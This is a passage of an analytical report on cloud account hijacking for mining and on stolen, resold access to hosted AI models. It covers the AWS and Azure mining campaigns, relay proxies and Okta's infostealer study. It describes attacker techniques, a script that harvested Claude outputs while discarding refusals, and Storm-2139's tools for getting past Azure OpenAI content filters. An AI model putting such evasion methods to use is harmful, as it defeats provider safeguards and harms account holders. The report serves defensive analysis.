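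The quarantine policy also has larger gaps. The Next Web reports a critique by Corey Quinn, a cloud cost consultant, who points out that a quarantined key can still take on other roles in the account, run commands on machines already running, and switch off CloudTrail. The Next Web describes this as one practitioner's reading of the policy, not a demonstrated attack, but the published list of denied actions doesn't include any of these actions.

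The first two matter most for AI compute. The quarantine applies to the user, so if that user can take on a role with permission to start GPU instances, the hijacker can start them through the role. If the firm already has GPU machines running, a hijacker may be able to use them without starting new ones, and the bill might barely change.

The quarantine also attaches only to users, groups and roles, not to the root user, so it would not restrict the 526 root keys in Truffle Security's survey, which are the most powerful ones. Some of the other keys in the survey may already be under quarantine, since a quarantined key still passes a basic test of whether it works.

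### Google keys that became secret after publication

Google's case is odder because it had told customers to paste their API keys into public web pages. A website that displays a Google map needs a key so that Google can identify which customer's project to bill. Anyone could read the key in the page's source, but this did little harm while the key only unlocked maps.

In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon explains how this changed. If someone at the firm switched on access to Gemini, Google's AI model, for a project, the project's existing keys could gain access too, unless the firm had restricted them. Google sent no warning. A stranger could then copy a key from the firm's website, run Gemini at the firm's expense and perhaps read files that its staff had uploaded.

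Leon, of Truffle Security, and his colleagues searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys with this access. Some belonged to banks, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed. Leon does not report that thieves used any of the exposed keys.

Truffle Security reported the problem in November 2025, and Google at first replied that the system was working as intended. In December, after seeing examples from its own websites, Google reclassified the problem as a bug and began cutting off the exposed keys' access to Gemini. Google says it will block leaked keys from accessing Gemini by default, warn their owners, and limit new keys made in AI Studio, its developer tool, to Gemini. Leon had not seen a fix for the underlying design when he published in February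 2026.

Blocking a key only from Gemini is less disruptive than AWS's quarantine, and the firm's maps should keep working. But Google, like AWS, has to find the key first. Permiso has seen similar hijackings of hosted models on Google's cloud and Microsoft's Azure.

### Keys stolen before they reach public code

Scanning public code finds only the keys that appear in it. Most programs rely on packages, which are ready-made code that developers download from shared libraries. In a software supply-chain attack, someone puts malicious code into a package, and that code runs on the machine of everyone who installs the package.

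The Shai-Hulud 2 attack of late 2025 worked this way through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The malware collected keys and passwords from each machine. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 machines in the stolen data, and at least 3,760 of the secrets were still valid. GitHub tokens made up much of the valid set, and GitGuardian gives no separate count of cloud keys. About 59% of the machines were automated systems that build and test software, not developers' own computers. Such systems often hold cloud keys because they need them to install the finished software.

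More attacks followed in 2026. SE Radio's *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management* (2026) discusses recent ones involving PyPI and Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws, and lists long-lived credentials among the recurring causes.

Keys also leak from private repositories. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones, probably because developers take less care when they don't expect outsiders to see their code. In October 2025, a group calling itself Crimson Collective stole 28,000 repositories from the consulting arm of the software company Red Hat. The repositories contained some clients' credentials, which the thieves claimed to have used to enter those clients' systems. A client could therefore lose a key through its consultant even if its own code contained none.

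Clark points out that AWS quarantines only keys it suspects are compromised. If a thief takes a key from a private machine and doesn't post it publicly, GitHub has nothing to report, and the key keeps all its permissions until AWS or the account holder notices what the thief is doing with it.

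## Mining campaigns: hijacked accounts used for computing at scale

Cryptocurrency mining is the best-documented type of computing job that hijackers run on stolen accounts. With some cryptocurrencies, people earn new coins by using their computers to solve numerical puzzles. These miners usually join a pool, a service that divides the puzzles among many machines and shares out the coins.

Microsoft notes in its 2023 study of hijacked Azure accounts that mining on rented machines loses money for anyone who pays the rent. This loss explains why miners steal computing, and it makes any mining on rented machines suspicious. Microsoft banned mining without prior approval in December 2022, and SiliconANGLE (2022) reports that Google, Oracle and DigitalOcean had similar bans. A provider therefore has good reason to step in when a customer's machine connects to a mining pool, whoever the customer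 is. Microsoft calls any such connection a strong indication of compromise.

AI jobs have no equivalent giveaway. A hijacker who trains a model downloads software and data from the same sites as thousands of paying customers, and a large GPU bill is normal for an AI company. Mining must be prominent in the record partly because it is easy to recognise. If a hijacker had fine-tuned a model for an afternoon on a busy company's account, the incident may well have gone unrecorded.

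### The AWS campaign of November 2025

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on November 2, 2025, about four weeks before the intrusion that Sysdig reconstructed. GuardDuty is AWS's service for detecting threats in customers' accounts. The hijacker had valid credentials with nearly administrator-level rights. AWS does not explain where the credentials came from.

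The hijacker first looked up each account's quotas to learn how many machines the account could run, then sent several "dry run" requests to start a machine. In a dry run, AWS checks whether the user has permission but doesn't start anything, so the test costs nothing and attracts little attention. The hijacker had miners running within ten minutes of getting in.

Some of the miners ran in containers, which are packages of software that AWS can run without the customer setting up a virtual machine. The hijacker created dozens of groups of containers, sometimes more than 50 groups in one attack. In AWS's example, the hijacker asked for ten copies of a container with 16 virtual processors each. Fifty groups of that size would use 8,000 virtual processors, if the account's quotas allowed it.

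The hijacker also used auto scaling, a feature that starts and stops machines to keep a group at a chosen size. The hijacker set up 14 groups, each with a target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999, for a combined target of 280 and a maximum of 13,986. When the groups had used up their quotas, the hijacker started more machines directly to use any remaining quota.

The hijacker set some groups to request GPU machines and others to request ordinary ones. The GPU list included the p4d family, the same family as the machine in the Sysdig case. For the GPU groups, the hijacker used spot instances, which are spare machines that AWS rents at a discount and can take back at short notice. Spot instances have their own quotas, so combining them with full-price machines gave the hijacker more computing power from each account.

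AWS does not report how many GPU machines started. An account that had never used GPUs may have had little or no quota for them. The container miner ran on CPU cores, and the machine type in AWS's published example has no GPU. So the campaign is firm evidence that hijackers request GPUs automatically and in bulk, but weaker evidence of how many they get.

### Clean-up and detection

The hijacker turned on termination protection, a setting meant to prevent accidental deletion, for every virtual machine. Anyone trying to shut down the miners had to switch it off first, and AWS warns that it can defeat automated clean-up tools. An auto scaling group also replaces the machines it loses until someone shrinks or deletes the group. AWS does not say how long the shutdown was delayed, but the account holder was paying for the machines throughout.

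The hijacker apparently had aims beyond mining. They created a new user with full access to AWS's email service, which AWS interprets as preparation for phishing. They also created a public web address that ran a small program without requiring a login.

AWS, which sells GuardDuty, says the service "quickly alerted customers" but does not say how quickly. AWS engineers recognised the campaign by noticing the same techniques in several customers' accounts. No single customer could have seen that pattern, and nobody could have found it in the customer records, which described unrelated customers who had done nothing wrong.

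AWS lists several signals that exposed the hijacker. GuardDuty can detect connections to mining pools and, if the customer has turned on an additional monitoring feature, mining software running on a machine. A hijacker training a model would trigger neither alert. But GuardDuty also detected that someone was using the credentials from an unusual network and location, and making requests unusual for those accounts. These signals don't depend on what the hijacker uses the machines for.

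### Hijacked Azure tenants and their quotas

On Azure, an organisation's users belong to its tenant, and the organisation buys computing through one or more subscriptions. Microsoft's 2023 study draws on its investigations of tenants that hijackers had used for mining. In nearly all of these tenants, the compromised users had no second login factor. The investigators found no sign of password guessing, so they suspect that most of the credentials had leaked.

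The victims incurred more than $300,000 in computing fees. Microsoft's wording does not make clear whether this was one victim's bill or the total for several.

Hijackers could use a tenant's existing quota or request more. Requesting more was risky because Microsoft reviews increases and some require a support ticket, but some hijackers did so up to a month before they started the machines. Microsoft does not describe what its reviewers checked. If they looked at the customer's file, they would have found a real organisation with a payment history, and the request would have come from a user in that organisation's tenant. A month's gap would also make it harder to connect the request with the mining.

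Hijackers who lacked permission to raise quotas used up the existing quota, often in region after region. In one case a hijacker deployed GPU machines across several subscriptions in three hours. The users whose logins the hijacker used had never started a machine, and nobody had run GPUs in that environment. A reviewer who compared the request with the user's own history would have had grounds to refuse it, but one who checked only the organisation's good standing would not.

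Two techniques in Microsoft's study would make it harder to work out who was responsible. Some hijackers moved a victim's subscription into their own tenant or another victim's. Part of the subscription's activity is then logged in the new tenant, where the original customer's investigators may be unable to read it. Other hijackers ran their operations from virtual machines inside legitimate tenants. Tracing the suspicious logins would then lead to another Azure customer, who had been correctly identified but might also be unaware of the hijacking.

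The hijackers preferred GPUs, particularly Nvidia's T4, V100 and A100. In February 2023, an A100 mined a version of the cryptocurrency Ethereum about seven times as fast as a T4. Some hijackers started machines in bulk through Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for building and training models. Although they used it for mining, they had obtained the chips and the service that an AI developer would want.

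Microsoft later described large campaigns against student and pay-as-you-go accounts on Azure. Many had weak or default passwords and no second factor. In some cases the intruders guessed passwords, and in others they placed themselves between the user and the real login page, which can give them a session token.

### The Ukrainian cases

In January 2023, a cloud provider told Europol, the European Union's police agency, that someone had compromised its customers' accounts. On January 9, 2024, Ukrainian police arrested a 29-year-old man in Mykolaiv. According to Europol's announcement, reproduced in Il Metropolitano's *Cryptojacker arrested in Ukraine over EUR 1.8 million mining scheme*, he is believed to have mined more than $2 million in cryptocurrency, and the account holders were left with huge bills.

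Ukraine's cyber police claimed that the suspect had created more than one million virtual computers, according to The Record's *Ukrainian arrested for infecting US cloud provider with cryptomining malware* and The Hacker News (2024). This is the best-known figure in the case, but it is not in Europol's announcement. The police also said that he had broken into 1,500 accounts with software that tried one password after another, and that the mining dated back to 2021. They did not name the provider, a well-known American company. Neither report describes a conviction.

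If the figures are right, he started an average of about 670 virtual computers per account, and each earned him about $2. Those averages fit a running total of small or short-lived machines much better than a million machines working at once. Europol says the computing used for mining usually costs more than the coins are worth. If that holds here, the customers lost more than he gained.

The provider had verified its customers, or at least had their billing details, so it knew whom to charge. But it found the suspect only with the help of two police forces, a year after its first report. By then the mining had been going on for at least two years.

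Ukrainian police announced a similar arrest in June 2025. They accused a 35-year-old man of breaking into more than 5,000 customer accounts at an international hosting company, according to The Record's *Ukrainian police arrest hacker who used hosting firm's servers to mine cryptocurrency*. ThaiCERT's *Ukrainian Authorities Arrest Hacker for Hijacking Over 5,000 Hosting Accounts* (2025) puts the estimated damage at $4.5 million, or at most $900 per account. The man had allegedly been carrying out cyberattacks since 2018, but he may not have been mining cryptocurrency that whole time.

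### How far mining resembles AI work

Mining is easy to spread across stolen accounts. Each machine works on its own piece of the puzzle, so it makes little difference whether 1,000 machines are in one building or in 300 accounts on four continents. If a provider shuts down half of them, the rest keep mining. Mining also needs no data and earns money almost at once, which suits a hijacker who expects to lose the account within days.

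Training a large model is much harder to split across machines than mining is. The machines have to exchange results constantly over fast connections, and losing some of them can halt the whole job until it restarts from a saved copy. A million small virtual computers would be close to useless for this, so the Ukrainian case doesn't show that a hijacker could train a frontier model.

Other AI work is closer to mining. Once a model is trained, each copy can answer users' requests separately, so a hijacker could run many copies of a freely available model on scattered GPU machines and sell access to them. Fine-tuning may need only a machine like the one in the Sysdig case. Neither job needs more computing power than the mining campaigns sought. The hijackers in these campaigns had, or at least tried to get, suitable chips, and replacing the mining program would have been easier than getting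 the chips.

The mining cases are mainly useful as evidence about access to GPUs. Hijackers checked quotas, requested higher ones and ordered GPU machines by the dozen, all under the names of properly identified customers. The cases don't reliably show how often hijackers do AI work, because much of the detection relies on signs that only mining leaves.

### How intruders get in, and what they want

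Security companies count different things when they report the causes of cloud intrusions. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) contains two sets of figures for the second half of 2025 that seem at first to conflict. One covers a subset of incidents in Google Cloud customers' environments, and the other covers cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled across the major clouds and online software services.

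| How intruders got in | Google Cloud, first half of 2025 | Google Cloud, second half of 2025 | Mandiant, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in customers' software | 2.9% | 44.5% | 2% |
| Weak or missing credentials (for Mandiant, any identity problem) | 47.1% | 27.2% | 83% |
| Misconfiguration | 29.4% | 21.0% | 7% |
| Exposed interfaces | 11.8% | 4.9% | Not listed separately |

Google Cloud reported that software flaws had overtaken credentials as an entry route in its own incidents for the first time since the report series began in 2021. Google suggests that its stronger default settings have closed the easier routes, which may be true but also reflects well on Google.

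The shift may rest on few incidents. Google's chart gives only percentages, but they match 34 incidents in the first half of 2025 and 81 in the second, or multiples of those numbers. If the totals were 34 and 81, incidents involving weak or missing credentials rose from 16 to 22 even though their share fell. Google also uses the 2.9% figure for the first half of the year both for all software flaws and for the most serious type alone, which is possible only if there were no other types in that period.

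The Mandiant cases differ partly because of which victims hire Mandiant. A company that suspects someone has stolen its customer data may well hire outside investigators, whereas one that finds a miner can often delete the machines and dispute the bill with the provider. Intruders targeted data in 73% of the Mandiant cases and took over computing or other services in only 5%. The report's examples of that 5% involve sending scam messages and hosting phishing pages, not mining. The Mandiant figures are therefore useful for learning how thieves obtain credentials but of little use for estimating how many of them want GPUs.

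In one of the Mandiant cases, in late 2025, an intruder entered the victim's environment with AWS keys that had probably leaked in a 2022 breach at a password management company. Malicious insiders accounted for 7% of the cases. Some were contractors whom criminals had paid for access to their clients' systems, and these contractors handed over browser records containing session tokens. This is better evidence of sold access than the "strawman" cases, although the report does not describe anyone using such access for GPU work.

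Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026) reviews a selection of incidents published over the previous year, so it can't show how common such incidents are. It finds that intruders got in through misconfiguration more often than through software flaws. In every incident where they got beyond the edge of a cloud environment, they used valid accounts. It also reports that attackers are increasingly interested in victims' AI services, both for profit and as a tool for further attacks.

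An intruder can get in through a software flaw, find credentials on the machine and use them to move through the rest of the account. One investigator might classify this under software and another under identity, which helps explain why the figures differ.

Evidence from 2026 is also mixed. Recorded Future (2026) counted 215 software flaws that attackers were actively exploiting in the first half of the year, 34% more than a year earlier, though this covers all kinds of systems, not only clouds. According to Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike found attackers exploiting new flaws faster and using flaws in AI server software to install miners. CrowdStrike also reported that cloud-focused cybercrime rose 171% over the past year. But Darktrace, another security company, reports that attackers are moving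 from software flaws to compromised identities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud and SaaS Environments Now Top Targets for Attackers* (2026). All three companies sell protection against these threats.

The identity problem would get worse if software flaws accounted for a larger share of break-ins. In December 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw called React2Shell in a popular tool for building websites, and within about 48 hours intruders were using it to install miners on Google Cloud customers' machines. Such an intruder doesn't need a stolen key or a new machine, because the miner runs on a machine that the customer's staff started, perhaps months earlier, for a legitimate purpose. Tying every launch to a verified employee would not reveal the intruder, since an authorized employee did launch the machine.

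### Ho Jun Jia's false identity

A better identity check might have stopped Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean who mined cryptocurrency on accounts he opened in other people's names. The U.S. Department of Justice announced 14 charges against him in *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* (2019) for using California and Texas residents' identities and card details. The Register's *US charges Singapore coin miner with conning cloud firms out of compute* (2019) dates the alleged scheme from October 2017 to February 2018.

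Ho's main victim was Marc Merrill, co-founder of the video game company Riot Games. *Mined Over Matter* (Yeo, 2024), an article for the Singapore police, describes how Ho got Merrill's personal data. Ho made counterfeit US driving licences for members of a dark-web forum and in return gained access to a restricted section, where he acquired the personal data of 70 people. He used Merrill's data to take over Merrill's online credit card accounts, and then impersonated him from a new Gmail address.

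The persona suited the scheme because a game developer could rent a lot of computing without surprising anyone. AWS and Google together provided about $5.4 million worth. AWS provided more than $5 million of that, and Ho was briefly among its largest users of data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Singapore man indicted for stealing cloud computing power for cryptomining* (2019). A Singapore court sentenced him to ten years in prison in June 2022 after he pleaded guilty to 12 charges, according to The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two, including Riot Games co-founder* (2022).

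Ho's computing cost far more than the $300,000 that Microsoft reported from hijacked accounts, probably in part because the cloud accounts were his own. Staff at a hijacked company may notice unfamiliar machines, but nobody else was monitoring Ho's accounts from the inside, and Merrill could find out only through charges to his card.

Since this was a fake sign-up, an identity check would have come at the right moment, but it would have needed to be rigorous. Merrill was a real person with a real card, so comparing names and payment details would have revealed little. If asked for a driving licence, Ho might have supplied one of his own counterfeits, quite possibly with his own photograph on it, in which case he would also have passed a comparison with his face on camera. An attempt to contact Merrill through the card account might have reached Ho instead.

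Checking the licence with its supposed issuer, or calling Riot Games on a publicly listed number and asking for Merrill, would have been more likely to expose the fraud. A similar call to one of the hijacked Azure customers would have reached the right organisation, and its staff would have truthfully confirmed that the account was theirs. The caller would have learned of the hijacking only by asking whether its staff had ordered the GPUs.

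## Stolen and resold access to hosted AI models

Cryptocurrency miners who hijack cloud accounts generally use the accounts themselves. Someone who steals access to a hosted AI model can instead sell it, and hundreds of buyers can share one stolen key, so most of the people sending prompts may have had nothing to do with the theft.

A customer of a hosted model only sends prompts and receives responses, whereas a customer who rents a GPU instance can install software on it and run any model they have a copy of. The host, which may be the model's developer (such as Anthropic) or a cloud provider (such as AWS), runs the model and charges for the amount of text processed. Someone who hijacks a hosted-model account therefore needs no GPU quota or skill in running models, though the model stays on the host's machines. Access is also easy to pass on to a buyer, who needs only a password and an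 address to send prompts to.

### From a stolen key to a product

Sysdig, which coined the term LLMjacking, described this trade in May 2024. According to Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models*, the intruders stole cloud credentials by exploiting a known flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. They then tried to use Claude models in the victim's account. Sysdig also found a script for testing stolen credentials against ten AI services.

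Thieves often collect credentials in bulk, without knowing which ones still work or what they unlock. They then use an automated check to find the useful ones, and don't need to know who the account holders are.

The script also contained a reference to a program for running a relay server, or reverse proxy. A buyer sends a prompt to the relay with a password from the relay's operator. The relay attaches one of its stolen credentials, forwards the prompt to the host and returns the response. Buyers can't copy the stolen credentials because they never see them. The operator can also replace a credential that stops working without telling anyone.

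*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarises Matt Lenhard's investigation of resellers, mostly in China, who run open-source relay software. The software spreads requests across a pool of credentials and also has legitimate uses.

When a prompt arrives through a relay, the host can look up the account holder and see the relay's network address. The account holder sees a bill, while a thief who has already sold the credential to the relay's operator sees nothing. The operator can read every prompt but may not know who wrote it. Many of these services take cryptocurrency and ask for no personal information, according to *Free tokens for sale*, a report by Okta, which sells login and identity software, so quite possibly no one else knows who the user is.

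### Sysdig's estimates of cost and demand

In May 2024, Sysdig calculated that a hijacker using Claude 2 could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. By September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put the figure at over $100,000 a day for the newer Claude 3 Opus. The first figure assumes the worst case, in which the hijacker uses up the account's quota in several regions, and the second scales it up for a more expensive model. Both are estimates rather than actual bills, and Sysdig sells software for preventing such attacks.

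Sysdig recorded about 85,000 requests to Bedrock over several months. Roughly 75,000 calls through Permiso's decoy account cost $3,500, so at the same rate Sysdig's requests would have cost about $4,000. But 61,000 of them came within three hours on July 11, which leaves an account holder little time to react.

Some hijackers didn't check whether prompt logging was on, so Sysdig could read their prompts. About 95% of the prompts were for role-play, mostly sexual. Other hijackers turned logging off.

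One hijacker had a model write a program that would converse continuously with Claude 3 Opus, discard any refusals and save the rest. Sysdig treats this as an example of hijackers improving their tools. The names of the output files suggest that the hijacker wanted synthetic text, perhaps to train another model. If so, the stolen account would have supplied training data without anyone using it to rent a GPU.

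Sysdig says that hijackers sell access to people whom AI services have banned and to people in sanctioned countries. It gives no example of a banned buyer, and its evidence for buyers in sanctioned countries is mainly one person in Russia, where Amazon had restricted its services after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. This person pasted in text from a university project about a chatbot for timetables and grades, and Sysdig used names in the text to place the user at a Russian university.

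Sysdig believes the prompts reached Claude through a bot hosted outside Russia. The student may well not have known that the bot ran on a stolen AWS key, although Sysdig calls the student an attacker. AWS's customer record would have led to the victim, and the network address would have led to the bot, so only the content of the prompt pointed to the student.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

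In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using paying customers' keys to generate prohibited content through its Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models. Candid.Technology's *Microsoft sues cybercriminals abusing its AI services* reports that nobody knew then how the thieves had obtained the keys. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people on December 19, 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*.

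According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of a network it calls Storm-2139 collected exposed customer credentials from public sources and resold access to AI models, with instructions for making harmful images. Some of these images were sexual images of celebrities, made without their consent. Microsoft divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images.

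The details come from Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), so they are allegations by one side. Azure customers must give an accurate name, location and contact details. To use the Azure OpenAI Service, they also had to meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria, a customer check designed specifically for AI. The stolen keys belonged to customers who had already passed this check.

The defendants' software copied the images to a computer at an AWS address in Virginia, which was one end of their connection to Azure. Tracing that connection back from Azure would have led to a competitor's data centre. AWS's records might have identified the customer renting the computer, but that customer may not have been the person operating it.

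CyberScoop reported that Microsoft could at first identify the defendants only by the websites and tools they used. The amended complaint names four alleged creators and providers, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The seven alleged users are still unnamed. Microsoft knows four by an alias and three by the country where each appears to live. Those three had used stolen access but, as far as Microsoft could tell, had not made any images that broke its rules.

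A court order let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on. Suspected members then began blaming one another, some of them in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users, whose operators allegedly stole keys and pretended that people had donated them. The sender may have had a grudge, but if the email is accurate, some users could have believed the keys had been donated.

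The complaint also describes a version of the relay program adapted to Google's cloud, for which one defendant had what appeared to be stolen Google keys. A provider investigating such a network would see only the requests sent to its own service.

### Okta's study of stolen sessions

Providers can search public sources for their customers' keys, as Storm-2139 did. They are much less likely to find credentials that an infostealer copies from a private computer. Criminals sell this data as "logs", each containing the passwords, tokens and keys from one infected machine. They use software to pick out the accounts they want, and some of this software has a setting for AI services.

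Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examines a batch of logs that someone released for free on the messaging app Telegram on August 2, 2026. The logs covered 5,871 machines in 162 countries. One machine, in Israel, became infected when its user downloaded a doctored copy of the video game *Hearts of Iron IV*.

Okta counted the session tokens that each company's services had issued, and how many of them had not expired when the batch came out.

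| Company | Session tokens | Not yet expired | Machines with a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 (94%) | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 (71%) | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 (29%) | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 (73%) | 245 |

Okta's conclusion that most of the machines held AI-related tokens is true only if every Google login counts as AI-related, because Google uses one login for email, Gemini and everything else. The Amazon figure likewise combines AWS with the shopping site. Tokens from Anthropic, whose logins are mainly for AI, appeared on 7% of the machines. OpenAI's tokens aren't in the table because they use a different format. Okta found 2,937 tokens in that format, most of them OpenAI's.

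An unexpired token may also have stopped working, because the service can end the session early. Okta says a thief would try these tokens first, but does not report trying them itself. It did find 24 API keys that still worked, for Google's Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, or about one for every 245 machines. The yield may be low because this was a free sample, which vendors release to attract subscribers, presumably keeping their best data for paying customers.

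*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), Okta's summary of its research, warns that thieves use special browsers and intermediary networks to replay stolen sessions. An unfamiliar network or location helped AWS spot the mining campaign of November 2025. That signal is weaker if the hijacker can connect from an address close to the victim's.

Okta also cites three large losses. In April 2026 a software architect was billed $25,000, and another organisation was billed nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud. An AI testing organisation lost $600,000 in AI credits after someone stole an API key. Okta doesn't connect any of these cases to the Telegram batch, and it sells products for detecting stolen sessions. But these are reported losses, unlike Sysdig's daily costs, and the largest is nearly 300 times what Permiso's decoy cost.

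AI companies can limit such losses. Okta reports that some now log affected users out and remove their payment cards. OpenAI and Anthropic also let customers cap spending on an API key.

### Fake sign-ups and hoarded credits

Okta's research on fake sign-ups covers accounts that resellers open or buy to use free credit. The provider bears most of the cost, and there is no hijacked customer to notice it.

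A service called Poison Claude offered Anthropic's models at 5% to 15% of the official price. It told customers that it pooled accounts with bonus credit, such as the $100 that AWS gave new customers, and sent each request through one of those accounts. Its operators accidentally exposed a page showing 881 users, 872 of them active. Okta thinks the access probably came from fraudulent registrations, though the service itself referred to buying accounts.

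Pooling also makes one user's behaviour harder to follow. If someone sends ten related prompts and the relay spreads them across ten accounts, each account's log contains only one of them. The same would happen with a pool of stolen keys.

Another reseller, Ecomagent, claimed to use the free credit that AI companies give to startups, which can reach $350,000 at Google. An example response on its website contained a marker typical of Google's cloud, but Okta found no such marker when it tested the service.

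At one AI video company, Okta counted more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 network addresses. Kirk says this happened over one month in 2026, which works out to about 3,500 attempts a day. The full report gives the period as June 1, 2023 to July 1, 2026, which works out to fewer than 100 a day, but 2023 may be a misprint for 2026.

Resellers in this market typically advertise discounts of 70% to 90%, according to Okta, but some buyers care more about access than price. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which draws on research by the think tank ChinaTalk, describes vendors who supply US models to developers in mainland China, where those models are restricted or unavailable. Buyers risk having a reseller sell their prompts or secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one they paid for.

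### Accounts sold by their verified holders

In April 2026, Anthropic said it would check some new customers' government identification against a live selfie, according to Okta. This check should stop many fake sign-ups, but it also gives resellers a reason to find real people who will pass it for them.

There is little solid evidence of how often this happens. InfoStealers' *The Pulling of Mythos Offline* shows criminals advertising AI accounts that have already passed verification. InfoStealers belongs to Hudson Rock, which sells intelligence on stolen credentials, and the advertisements may be false. Okta describes one vendor who offered a "created" AI account for $40 and falsely claimed that it would become a paid membership after the free trial. InfoStealers also says that the sellers of verified accounts create them by illicit methods, so some were probably opened with false identities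 and without a willing holder.

The personal blog aritang claims that resellers pay people in poor countries a few dollars for photographs of their faces, then use the photographs with fake documents to verify Claude accounts. The people photographed would be closer to willing account holders, but the documents would still be false, and the blog is a weak source. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a site advertising verified email and social media accounts for $2.10 to $40. These aren't AI accounts, but the prices suggest that verified accounts can be cheap.

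Someone can open an account with their own passport and face, then sell the login. The passport is genuine, and the provider's record of who opened the account is correct. If the provider asks for another selfie a month later, the account holder can supply one, perhaps for an extra fee. Repeating the check could lock out a thief, but it won't stop a buyer if the account holder keeps helping them pass.

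| How the reseller gets access | Identity on file | Who pays the host | Who is likely to complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals a key or session | The real holder's | The holder | The holder, once the bill arrives |
| Opens an account for free credit | False or stolen | Nobody, while the credit lasts | The host, or a person whose identity was stolen |
| Buys an account from its verified holder | The real holder's | The holder or reseller, depending on the deal | The host, if it notices |

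Microsoft's customer agreement forbids customers from renting out or lending its products, so Microsoft could close the account of a customer who did this, but it would have to discover the arrangement first.

### What the host of a model can observe

A company that rents out GPU instances can see which machines a customer is running, how long they run and how much data they send, but it does not normally see what the software on them is doing. A company that hosts a model receives every prompt and produces every response, so it can examine both and refuse a single request without closing the account.

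The Azure OpenAI Service automatically passes each prompt and response through models that check for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade what they find at four levels of severity. When a response arrives in pieces, the service holds back each piece until the filter has checked it. Storm-2139's tools were designed to get around such safeguards, and the complaint alleges that they produced thousands of harmful images.

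In this arrangement Microsoft does the filtering, although OpenAI developed the models. When a cloud provider hosts a model, the developer sees only what the provider passes on. A developer that hosts its own model can look for patterns across all its customers. For example, Anthropic built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, though Okta reports that Anthropic plans to remove it because the company has since developed other methods.

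Content filters detect forbidden requests, so they can miss someone who uses a stolen account only for permitted ones. The Russian student's request was harmless, and the requests of three of the alleged Storm-2139 users apparently were too. A host could instead look for signs that many people are using one key, such as a sudden mixture of languages and subjects, but a company with a customer-service chatbot also sends thousands of strangers' prompts through one key. Willison reports that some resellers pass their customers' prompts through other companies' unprotected support bots, where the prompts would be mixed in with real customers' questions.

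A host therefore has a better chance than an IaaS provider of noticing that something is wrong with an account. Prompts alone usually don't reveal who is responsible, since few people identify themselves in them. Kirk warns that a cyberattack is far harder to trace to its source when the attacker has used stolen AI access.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar and models on rented machines

Some companies download a freely available model and run it on their own or rented machines. If they leave the server open to the internet without a password, a reseller can use it without stealing a credential.

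Cohen and Fogel (2026) work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, they describe how they believe a reselling operation worked. Automated scanners searched the internet for exposed AI servers. Within two to eight hours on average, computers linked to an online marketplace began testing what the scanners had found, including which models each server offered and how good the responses were. The marketplace advertised access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. Cohen and Fogel attribute the operation to someone using the alias "Hecker", partly because that name appeared on the marketplace's administration page.

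Pillar's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Some may not have been connected to the marketplace, since Cohen and Fogel attribute 60% of the attack traffic in late January to someone else, who was looking for servers that connect AI models to other software. The sessions are also better evidence of searching and testing than of sales, because the link to the marketplace is based on shared infrastructure and timing. Pillar calls this the first attributed LLMjacking campaign with a commercial marketplace, but Microsoft had named alleged resellers of stolen access 11 months earlier.

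SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* notes that the attacks mainly affected models that organisations run themselves. When such a model runs on a rented GPU machine, no outside host reads the prompts. As with the React2Shell miners, the customer's own staff started the machine, and the strangers' prompts leave no entry in a log like CloudTrail.

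## The US proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers

On January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify who their foreign customers are. The White House's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), the text of Executive Order 13984, says that foreign hackers rent American servers to attack American targets, then move to new servers and destroy the evidence before officials can obtain records through legal process. It adds that foreign resellers make the hackers even harder to detect.

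The order is about hacking and does not mention AI. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, directed the Department of Commerce to require providers to report foreign customers who train certain large AI models. Commerce covered both orders in one proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which came about two and a half years after the first order's deadline.

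The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. Its AI provisions were based on Biden's order. Kelly and Saade note that Trump rescinded that order shortly after returning to office in January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in place. Commerce expected to give providers up to a year to comply with any final version.

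### Who counts as a customer

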